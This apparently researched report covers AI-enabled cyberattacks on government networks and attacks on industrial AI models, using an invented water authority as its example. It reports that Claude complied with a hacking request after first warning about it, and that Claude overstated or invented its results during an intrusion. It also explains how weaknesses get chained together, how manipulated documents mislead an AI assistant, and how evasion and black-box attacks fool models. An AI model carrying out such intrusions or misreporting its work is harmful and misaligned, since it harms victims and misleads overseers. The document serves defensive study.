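# AI-enabled attacks on government systems and industrial AI models, and how to simulate them in advance

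## What is being attacked, and what does AI add?

An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which an AI system does some of the work, from drafting a deceptive email to carrying out most of the intrusion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure. In November 2026, it reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* that it had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. Attackers can also target the AI models that governments and industrial firms use for tasks ranging from predicting equipment breakdowns to answering questions from the public. To learn in advance how an attack would unfold, defenders simulate it on paper, on a copy of the network or against the live system.

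American official documents from late 2026 often call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI). The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", so CISA writes of "super intelligence (SI) agents". According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order borrows the definition of AI already in US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Elsewhere, the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. From here on, this report uses "AI" for both "artificial intelligence" and the order's "Super Intelligence".

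This report uses an invented public body, the Tarn Valley Water Authority, as a running example. The authority supplies drinking water to 300,000 people from two treatment works. It has a small IT department, a tight budget and a lot of old equipment.

### Three kinds of target

Government IT means the everyday office and online systems of a public body. At Tarn Valley, these are a web portal where poorer households apply for a benefit that lowers their water bills, staff accounts for email and files, and a billing system that a contractor runs on its own servers. The portal holds applicants' incomes and bank details. The contractor holds much of the same data and has a standing connection to the authority's network, so a thief who can't break into the authority's systems directly may try the contractor's instead.

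AI models in use are a newer kind of target. Tarn Valley has a fault predictor, a model that uses vibration and temperature readings from the pumps to warn which is likely to fail. It also uses a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text) to answer customers' questions on its website. An attacker could do harm without a conventional break-in by making the fault predictor miss a failing pump, or by making the website assistant tell people that contaminated water is safe.

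The phrase "industrial AI model" has two meanings, and both apply here. Engineers often use it for a model that helps run equipment, like the fault predictor. In Chinese policy documents, it usually means a large language model adapted to one sector, such as steel, power or water. A sector model might draft maintenance plans or explain an alarm to an operator, and many firms may share the same one.

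Another target is operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Tarn Valley's controllers open valves and set the dose of chlorine. Customers may complain if the billing system goes down for an afternoon, but stopping the treatment works for that long would have more serious consequences. *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), compares the usual assumptions of academic research with operators' conditions. Researchers tend to assume that they can inspect the models and control the test environment. Operators have plants that run continuously, suppliers' models they cannot inspect, old controllers connected to newer IT, and very little time for testing.

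### Tool, target or accident

When a criminal uses a language model to write the email that fools a Tarn Valley clerk, AI is the attacker's tool. The CISA alert and most public discussion of AI and cybersecurity are about this use.

AI is the target when the attacker manipulates the model itself. The main methods are prompt injection, which hides instructions in what a model reads; data poisoning, which tampers with its training data; and evasion, which alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how such an attack could reach physical equipment. An electricity grid operator has an AI assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices, and someone tampers with one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally normal, and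 a tired operator with several alarms sounding accepts it. The example shows why a list of separate targets can mislead, since tampering with a document damages the grid through the model's bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 overview of research on general-purpose AI, similarly warns that an organisation that relies on an AI system to guard its network may be vulnerable to other attacks once someone compromises that system.

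The remaining role involves no attacker. Suppose Tarn Valley's engineers use what they believe is a sealed copy of the network to test an AI system that searches for weak points, but somebody has left a live connection to the real network. The system carries on with its task and knocks out a working server. Harm from software without an attacker is much older than AI. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, an article for CISA, mention the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. When an AI system is being tested, preventing such harm is mostly up to the testers, who have to make sure the copy has no connection to the real network.

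### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts divide an intrusion into stages. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. It has 14 categories, but five stages are enough to follow the argument: reconnaissance, entry, gaining privileges, moving through the network, and theft or disruption.

AI's contribution in each case depends on how much of the work a person still has to do. A chatbot gives advice that a person must carry out. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out on a computer and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. An agentic offensive framework is software that lets such agents carry out stages of an intrusion towards a goal that a person sets.

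*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a rough measure of which tasks attackers hand over to AI. Guru, Moix and Klein work at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. They examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted the accounts' activity by ATT&CK category. The sample leaves out attackers who used other companies' models, those Anthropic never caught, and those whose records were too thin to classify.

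*Reconnaissance* is the search for a victim and a way in. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) describes how agents can summarise public websites, job advertisements, exposed online services, leaked passwords and the links between a firm and its suppliers. For Tarn Valley, a job advertisement reveals the make of the control system and a procurement notice names the billing contractor. A patient person could always have found both, but a small water authority was rarely worth a week of searching. AI removes this protection by reducing the work involved. The paper makes the same point about small and medium-sized firms, which automated campaigns can now include without anyone having chosen them.

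*Entry* usually means deceiving a person or exploiting a flaw in software. Older attack tools follow fixed scripts and fail when the victim's system differs from the one the script was written for. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), AI agents can look for several flaws, link them into one route and change the plan as they go; they can also gather personal details and rewrite a deceptive message until it is convincing. At Tarn Valley, the email to the clerk would mention the real contractor and a real invoice.

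There is good evidence that AI systems can find software flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that one system found 77% of the flaws planted in real software by the organisers of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in the competition's final. It also cautions that results from tests in which the AI can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. An attacker may not need a zero-day, a flaw that the maker does not know about and has not fixed. CISA found that agentic offensive frameworks target the same vulnerabilities as before. In Guru and colleagues' sample, the most common use of AI was building tools, chiefly malicious software, which also belongs to the stage before or around entry into a system. Claude helped 69% of the account holders do this.

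*Gaining privileges* comes next. The clerk's account opens little beyond the clerk's own files, so the attacker wants an administrator's powers. An agent can search the machine it has reached for stored passwords and insecure settings, try what it finds, and read the error messages when something fails. Attackers had used AI less at this stage. Guru and colleagues put the share at 22.5% for gaining privileges and for the final, damaging stage.

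*Moving through the network*, which specialists call lateral movement, takes the attacker from the first machine to the ones that matter. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), agents could study the network they have entered, identify its valuable parts and tailor their next actions to that victim. Human experts do this too, but their time is expensive, so they have reserved it for high-value targets. At Tarn Valley, the valuable part might be the connection between the office network and the treatment works. Properly separating the two would block the agent at this stage, which is why CISA lists such separation among its urgent recommendations.

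Only 54 of the 832 account holders, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement. They were also the most worrying, averaging 56.4 on Anthropic's own 0-to-100 risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The gap is a reason for attention, but it doesn't show that their attacks were more likely to succeed, because the scale measures how concerning the misuse is.

*Theft or disruption* is the attacker's goal. An agent can read thousands of stolen documents and pick out the few worth selling or using for blackmail. The work this takes used to limit how much a thief could gain from any one victim. Disruption at Tarn Valley could mean locking the billing files for ransom or interfering with the pumps, though the latter requires knowledge of the plant as well as access to it.

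In early 2026, attackers used AI heavily in preparation and lightly inside the victim's network, but this was already changing. Between the first and second halves of the year Guru and colleagues studied, tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while the search for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. The share of account holders they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, although they say better detection may explain some of the increase.

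A count of techniques also leaves out how an attacker links them together. One group in the sample, whose espionage campaign Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It still received the maximum score of 100, because it had built software around Claude that let the model move from one stage of the attack to the next and make decisions along the way. By Anthropic's estimate, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, AI did 80–90% of the work in that campaign and people stepped in only at critical decisions. The report mentions no known attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. It attributes this to agents issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were and failing to recover from simple errors. About nine months later, in November 2026, Google's analysts described what they called the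 first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

So far AI has added speed and scale more than new methods. CISA says that agentic offensive frameworks do not change attackers' techniques but let them reach more organisations and try more routes into each. The old defences still work for a well-run network, but Tarn Valley has put off a software update for six months and was relying on attackers not getting round to it. Speed can also make attacks easier to detect. The tools in Google's case left conspicuous traces, and CISA tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity.

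### Ways of simulating an attack

A *threat model* states who might attack, what they want, what access they have and what they can do. Tarn Valley's might include both a criminal gang that wants a ransom, starts with no access and has an agentic offensive framework, and a contractor's employee with a grudge and a working password. Writing a threat model takes a few days and determines which attacks are worth simulating, but it cannot show whether any defence would work.

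A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed time. Breaking into the benefits portal shows the authority what to repair, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the portal is secure, because other testers, or the same ones with more time, might still find a way in. CISA offers these tests to public bodies and infrastructure operators, and Spring and Bawa write that partners have begun to request them for language models.

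*Red-teaming* is the broader practice of authorised testing in which people or software act as the attacker to find weaknesses. A red team at Tarn Valley might try to reach the chlorine controls by any route on an agreed list, without warning the staff on duty, to see whether anyone notices. The term has become broader for AI systems. Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation of both safety and security, which includes harmful answers that no attacker provoked. They also argue that it belongs within ordinary software testing, which has four decades of experience to draw on, and that AI requires some adaptation but not a separate discipline.

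Testers also have to adapt to chance, because a language model may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth. They repeat their attempts and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. If 3 attempts in 200 get the website assistant to reveal another customer's bill, the rate is 1.5%, and an attacker who automates a thousand attempts a day would collect about fifteen bills daily. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* argues for recurring tests. At Tarn Valley, the supplier updates the model and the authority connects it to another database, so last year's result no longer describes the current system.

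A *cyber range* is an isolated copy or imitation of a network in which attacks can run to completion. Tarn Valley could run an AI attacker on a copy of its office network, time how long it takes to reach an administrator's account, then add one defence and run the attack again. Doing this on the live network would be irresponsible. However, the copy is usually tidier than the original and has no distracted staff.

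A *digital twin* is a running simulation of a particular plant or process that responds as the real one would. A cyber range can show that an attacker reaches a water plant's chlorine controls. The twin then shows how the water changes after a false command, which alarm sounds first, and how many hours the operators have before bad water reaches a tap. These predictions are only as accurate as the engineers' model of the plant, and an attacker may push the plant into conditions in which nobody has checked the model.

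In a *tabletop exercise*, which needs no technology, the people responsible meet to talk through their response to an invented incident. The exercise doesn't test whether the firewall works, but it is good at exposing gaps in authority. CISA urges organisations to rehearse their plans for attacks by agentic offensive frameworks and to name in advance the people who may carry out approved emergency measures. At Tarn Valley, the discussion might stall within ten minutes because nobody in the room knows whether the night operator may cut the contractor's connection without first phoning the contractor.

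## How have attackers used AI against public bodies so far?

The earliest documented uses were modest. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing the accounts of five groups linked to the Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean governments. The groups had used language models to look up technical subjects, translate documents, correct code and draft messages. The North Korean group had looked for experts on regional defence and drafted text suitable for deceptive emails. People still chose the victims and carried out the break-ins. Microsoft had not yet seen a significant attack that depended on the models, and OpenAI thought the models added little to what the groups could already do with ordinary tools.

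Google later found attackers using AI to speed up their research, and also found a newer malicious program, PROMPTSPY, that comes closer to automation. PROMPTSPY uses a language model to interpret the state of the infected machine and generate commands to suit it, whereas ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance.

AI has also made it easier to impersonate officials. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Many of the recipients were current or former officials. The impostors build trust, then send a link that gives them access to the victim's account, and use its contact list to find the next victims. That summer, American newspapers reported a State Department cable about someone who had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio by voice and text to contact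 three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. In such frauds, AI generates the voice and the wording, but a person still picks the victims and uses the stolen accounts.

### The first campaigns run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which it estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into several of them.

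The human attackers chose the targets, built the software that passed tasks to Claude and deceived it about the purpose of the work. They decided when to move from searching to breaking in, and what data to take. Between those decisions, Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't tell which government agencies lost data, or how much.

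Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as discoveries. Someone had to check these results before acting on them, and Forrester suggests that this may limit how much of an attack can run without people. The mistakes are also a reason to be careful with the 80–90% figure, because it describes how much of the work Claude did, and some of that work was worthless.

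Security Arsenal, a security vendor, describes an even more automated intrusion into a Taiwanese government network and dates it to about four days in early July 2025. The Israeli firm Dream documented the case and found eight coordinated AI agents working with very little human oversight. The attackers took over accounts and stole data. Investigators suspect a group linked to China. This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's because Security Arsenal partly infers the stages of the attack from how such agents are usually built.

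According to Gambit Security, another Israeli firm, an unidentified attacker used Claude to break into Mexican public bodies for about a month from December 2025. Bloomberg reported the findings in February 2026. Gambit said the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility. It said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure cannot be the number of living taxpayers.

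The attacker wrote instructions in Spanish. Claude at first warned about the apparent purpose of the requests but eventually complied. It found weaknesses in the networks, wrote programs to exploit them and worked out how to automate the theft. When Claude got stuck, the attacker asked ChatGPT for advice. Anthropic banned the accounts. Some alleged victims dispute the findings. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach.

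Gambit did not think a foreign government was behind the attack. If the firm is right about the extent of the theft, an attacker without a state's resources used commercial chatbots to steal from several public bodies in a few weeks.

### Ready-made attack frameworks

The group in Anthropic's case had to build its own software around the model. During 2026, more attackers learned to do the same, and then free frameworks made this unnecessary.

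In September 2026, Google reported that advanced groups were moving from asking models questions to running agents. In one case from the second quarter of the year, described by SecurityBrief Asia, attackers took over part of an organisation's cloud systems, then planned, built and ran a campaign to collect login details in bulk, all in under six hours. In this kind of operation, agents can manage the scanning and recover from errors, which used to require a person. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* notes that Google had not yet seen AI carry out a real attack alone from start to finish.

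ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that every attacker probably now uses AI "in some capacity". That phrase covers both a criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling in an email and one who runs a team of agents.

Most of the autumn's warnings involved ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework that a Chinese engineer had published in July for authorised security testing. The user picks a language model and states a goal in ordinary words, and a team of agents works through the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to data theft.

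On 21 October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked ARTEX to a group that the company calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese government. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that the group had broken into organisations in government, defence, aerospace, finance, manufacturing, technology and energy since September. Once inside, it explored the network, collected passwords and tried to gain higher privileges. Most of its attempts to break in failed, but Microsoft says that it gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations".

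The group also attacked through a supplier, ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other organisations' IT. One of its services backs up customers' Microsoft 365 email and documents, and customers had given this service standing permission to access their accounts. The attackers stole the service's credentials and used ARTEX to help try those permissions on one customer after another.

*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's figure of more than 2,250 "tenants" reached. A tenant is one organisation's own area of the Microsoft cloud. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* describes these as attempted sign-ins, so the figure isn't a count of break-ins. Tarn Valley's billing contractor has a standing connection to the authority's network, which would give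 an attacker the same kind of opening.

Also in October, a criminal group began using ARTEX against the financial sector, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). By 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used it, including North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that US agencies blame for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies. All six used it to speed up what they were already doing.

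Google's language changed over the same weeks. Its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, referred to "machine-speed intrusions" and offered guidance on repairing the damage. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) followed on 16 November with the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed groups and criminal gangs were adopting frameworks of cooperating agents.

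### What the government notices found

In its 13 November alert on ARTEX, the FBI wrote that the tool lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once (quoted in Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI is concerned that attacks which used to need a skilled team may now need only someone who can describe a goal. However, most of the named users of ARTEX are experienced state groups, so the best-documented cases provide little evidence of what beginners can do with it.

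On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift. Since at least October, attackers using AI have run campaigns around the world against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The attackers' servers held scripts for finding login pages, testing how the pages worked and trying passwords against many accounts.

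The incidents in CISA's alert of 30 November affected every level of American government, including tribal and territorial bodies. CISA names five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. It doesn't identify the victims or describe what they lost, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were hit.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has a rough measure of each framework's popularity, based on servers around the world that run AI-enabled attack tools. *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), its advisory of 21 November, links about 46% of those servers to ARTEX, 28% to CyberStrikeAI and 14% to PentAGI. These are shares of servers, so they don't show which tool has caused the most damage. The advisory doesn't name Cairn, which features in one of the most important cases of the autumn.

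Servers running ARTEX had also been probing Canadian organisations for several months. Such targeting shows only that the tool can reach the systems, and the advisory states that it "is not an indication of compromise".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view on 24 November, as the news site CyberScoop reported. The centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

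### Speed and volume

The most quoted measure of speed comes from attacks by Storm-0940. Microsoft found that in several cases the group took less than three hours to get from choosing a target to holding privileged access to the target's cloud systems. In October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) repeated the figure in its account of Storm-0940. Greig later wrote that Canadian officials had dealt with the incidents themselves, but the figure appears to come from Microsoft's investigation. It describes the group's quickest successes and is not an average, since most attempts failed and so have no finishing time.

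Even a few such cases matter to defenders. If an attack on Tarn Valley began at one in the morning and the duty engineer saw the first alarm at seven, the attacker would already have had administrator access for three hours or more.

The attacks also produced a lot of traffic. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. It recorded more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October alone, according to Greig. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout, which means the system had blocked the account after too many wrong passwords. Most of this traffic therefore achieved nothing, but it took the attackers little effort, and the defenders had to find the few successful sign-ins among the failures.

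Two broader measures suggest that the number of breaches rose too. Companies that help victims recover from attacks told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to the Japanese news site Nippon.com. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or at most seven a day.

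Neither measure isolates the effect of AI. The recovery firms counted all breaches, whatever tools the attackers used, and each firm sees only its own customers. Nippon.com writes that many of the Japanese cases probably involved AI, but reports to the regulator don't show how the attackers got in. A single break-in at a supplier can also lead several of its customers to file reports. Such a steep rise while free attack frameworks were spreading is still good circumstantial evidence that AI contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

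### How investigators recognise an automated intrusion

The FBI lists three general signs that a network intruder is an AI agent rather than a person: it makes decisions very quickly, modifies and retries failed requests almost at once, and uses newly found passwords immediately. ARTEX also tends to produce sudden bursts of traffic, new account names within seconds, and files with sequentially numbered names.

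The second of these signs is the most informative. Conventional attack scripts are also fast, so speed alone doesn't prove that AI is involved. A script usually repeats the same request or moves on to the next item on its list, whereas an agent reads the error message and adjusts its next attempt. Greig's *Microsoft* (2026), an article on the company's findings of 25 November, describes ARTEX sending many different requests in a short time and retrying variations of the same technique.

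Some attackers leave plainer evidence in the short label that a program normally sends to a website to identify what kind of software it is. Some of the attackers' labels contained the word "artex". Such labels are easy to change, and the FBI says attackers may copy the name of the victim's own website into them or add reassuring words such as "authorized". Microsoft therefore regards behaviour as the most reliable sign.

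These signs work partly because current tools do little to hide their activity. ARTEX doesn't hide its activity at all unless the user sets it up to. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security thinks that much current activity is noisy enough for skilled defenders to notice, but expects it to become more targeted and harder to detect. Investigators may already be missing attackers who tell their agents to slow down.

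Better evidence comes from records that attackers carelessly leave exposed. In a case involving South Korean banks, the intruder left folders of Claude session records open to the internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), an article mainly about another attack. Such records show what the attacker asked for and what the model did, but they also skew the public record towards attackers who make this mistake.

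### How small weaknesses become a serious breach

The FBI found that attackers using AI quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Security teams usually rate weaknesses one at a time and repair the worst first, which can leave minor weaknesses in place that an attacker could combine.

At Tarn Valley, the first might be a forgotten supplier website that still accepts logins. The site reveals which staff names have accounts. One of those accounts belongs to a clerk who has reused a password from another service, and the site doesn't require a second proof of identity. The clerk can open a shared folder where a technician once saved the backup system's password. The backup system has administrator privileges that somebody granted during a weekend repair and never removed.

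An auditor might rate each of these mistakes as low or moderate severity, but together they lead from the public internet to control of the network. A person could follow the same route but would first have to find it among many that lead nowhere, a search that is more practical for AI agents.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose a network has 200 possible routes, each open only if four particular weaknesses are all present, and each weakness has a 30% chance of being present. Any one route then has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 chance of being open, or about 0.8%. The chance of finding at least one open route in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)ⁿ. A person with time to try ten routes would succeed about 8% of the time, while agents that try all 200 would succeed about 80% of the time using the same techniques on the same network.

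The calculation assumes that the routes are independent. In a real network, many routes depend on the same few weaknesses, such as the backup account with excessive privileges. This reduces the advantage of trying every route, and fixing one weakness closes many routes.

The FBI also warns of attackers who take over "non-human identities". These are accounts that programs use, like the backup system's, and the digital keys that let one service connect to another. They often have broad, permanent permissions, and their activity blends into normal operations. The attackers in the ConnectWise case relied on permissions of this kind.

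### Has AI brought new methods?

CISA says the frameworks bring no new techniques or vulnerabilities. Microsoft likewise says that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, and the Canadian centre says the same of Storm-0940's methods. A case Amazon published on 20 November is the best test of the claim so far.

On 10 September, Amazon's analysts found a server with a copy of Cairn, a free framework like ARTEX, left open to anyone on the internet. The server still held the user's instructions and the agents' output, so the analysts could see how the attack had unfolded. Over about 48 hours, the user had given the agents network addresses belonging to universities in East Asia and told them to take control of a machine. The agents then planned their own steps and adjusted them as they went (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*).

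Several operations failed. In one, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours without making progress. In another, they collected about 80 real usernames from sources such as staff directories, laboratory websites and academic papers, then spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations, none of which worked.

The agents had more success with an open-source program that uses AI to work with medical images. Bot Mutiny reports that they took about 11 minutes to get from studying the program's connections to placing files on the university's server. In a later session, they gained full control of the machine. At another point, the attacker gave the agents a connection into a second university, which ran the same program. Amazon infers that the attacker had already used the same flaw to get in. Neither account mentions stolen data.

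Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no patch, warning or earlier mention in any vulnerability database. This is good evidence that the flaw was not publicly known, although someone may have known of it privately. The program's developers have since fixed it. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the attack was linked to China, based on instructions in Simplified Chinese, the server's clock settings and the choice of targets.

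The case supports CISA's claim about techniques, because the flaw let an outsider misuse a file upload, a kind of mistake that human testers have looked for for many years. But CISA's claim about vulnerabilities needs an exception if Amazon is right that agents can find flaws nobody has listed, and can do so during an attack. Installing updates promptly would protect Tarn Valley against the known flaws that make up most of the record, but no update exists for a zero-day.

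One success among several failures doesn't show how often such attacks will succeed. A specialist program for medical images may also have received much less scrutiny than a widely used email system. Still, Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, who has studied Cairn's use in attacks on online retailers, considers Cairn more significant than ARTEX. Cairn isn't built around the usual steps of a cyberattack, so its agents' actions are harder to predict. Google has also seen Cairn used in intrusions at US aerospace companies.

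The Cairn records also help to explain why official descriptions of autonomy differ. In November, Google described one attack by Russian-speaking hackers as fully automated. On 21 November, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote that attacks were "not yet fully autonomous", because people choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation. Both descriptions partly fit the Cairn case. A person wrote the list of targets and sometimes intervened, but for hours at a time the agents decided what to do next.

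### Confirmed and suspected cases

The evidence that attackers used AI is strongest when investigators have the attacker's instructions or the model's output. Anthropic had these records because the attackers used its model, and Amazon got them from the open server. CISA's incidents are also confirmed, in that the agency responded to them and identified the type of tool. But without names or details, outsiders can't match them to particular breaches in the news.

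Canada's government has confirmed a breach and said that AI played a part, but its account developed over several days. In late September, the Canadian centre reported suspicious activity on public websites, including the government's own, with suspected AI agents involved. On 30 November, eSecurity Planet's *Canada Warns of Service Shutdowns After Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) still distinguished a confirmed breach of the country's export-permit system from suspected AI-assisted attacks on government networks. The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) reported that the intruders appeared to be using AI-enabled tools. Officials warned that they might take some public web pages offline while repairing flaws.

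Prime Minister Mark Carney was more definite on 1 December, saying that the attack had compromised data and that AI had aided it, according to Digital Journal's *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand put the number of affected documents at about 125,000. The theft is therefore certain, and AI's involvement is supported by Carney's statement, but how much of the work AI did is not yet clear.

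Bureau of AI lists the European Commission among the targets of campaigns linked to ARTEX. As with the probing of Canadian organisations, this does not establish what the attackers obtained.

The most prominent American cases are less certain. In late November, *The New York Times* and the news site NextGov reported that attackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Greig repeats this as an allegation.

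Many other US bodies disclosed breaches in the same weeks. Greig lists the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, along with the federal courts and the FBI, but doesn't say which of these attacks involved AI. Officials have also attributed most of the outages at US government services in this period to technical faults. Some of the breaches may be among the incidents that CISA counted, but a date in November 2026 is not evidence that the attackers used AI agents, since criminals and spies were breaking into government networks long before they had such agents.

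## How can the AI models used in industry and government be attacked?

Most break-ins exploit a software mistake or a stolen password, but an attack on an AI model can succeed even when the software has no mistakes, because it exploits what the model learned from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a standard vocabulary for these attacks. It distinguishes predictive models, which output a number or a category, from generative models, which produce text, images or code. Most industrial models are still predictive. At Tarn Valley, the fault predictor is predictive and the website assistant is generative.

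The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what the attacker wants. An attacker may want to make a model unusable, make it give wrong answers, or get private information about the model or its training data. With a generative model, an attacker may also want help that the model is supposed to refuse.

Attacks also differ in the access they require. Some require control of the training data, the finished model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use. Others require only being able to query the model, as any user can. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, a *grey-box* attacker might know the type of model but not its internal settings, and a *black-box* attacker knows almost nothing. Researchers study white-box attacks to find the worst case, but black-box attacks are the most practical.

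Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such a proof for the widely used machine-learning methods. The defences below are therefore supported mainly by experimental evidence, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, a small change to the input can make a model misclassify it. Suppose Tarn Valley's fault predictor has learned to separate the vibration patterns of healthy pumps from those of failing ones. Some failing pumps have readings close to the boundary between the two groups, so a small change to those readings can make the predictor classify the pumps as healthy.

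A white-box attacker can calculate which change to the input moves the output fastest. A black-box attacker can send many slightly different inputs and observe how the outputs change, typically needing fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find a change that fools it, and try the same change on the real one. This can work because models that do the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

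The change can also be physical. Researchers have used printed spectacle frames to make face recognition systems misidentify people, and black and white stickers to make a classifier mislabel road signs. A factory camera that inspects parts for cracks could be open to the same kind of attack if an attacker can reach the parts.

Outside laboratories, people have used cruder methods that require no technical knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool ID.me, a service that checked faces for American state agencies paying unemployment benefits. People wore masks, showed photographs or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. The count doesn't show how many succeeded. In a later case, prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

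Models that predict a quantity are vulnerable too. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) explains that an attacker may push a forecast away from the true value or pull it towards a chosen one. Electricity companies can use AI to forecast demand, and some of these models use public weather data. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers what happens if someone tampers with that data while an operator is restoring power after a blackout. If false temperatures make the forecast too low, the operator may reconnect more demand than the grid can carry. The attacker would not need to break into the operator's own computer network. This is a research scenario, not a recorded incident. Comparing data from two independent weather services would make the attack harder.

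Much of the industrial research concerns anomaly detectors, models that learn how a plant normally behaves and raise an alarm when its behavior differs. A simple detector measures the distance between the plant's actual state and the predicted state, and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. An attacker who keeps the distance below the threshold can do slow damage without setting off the alarm.

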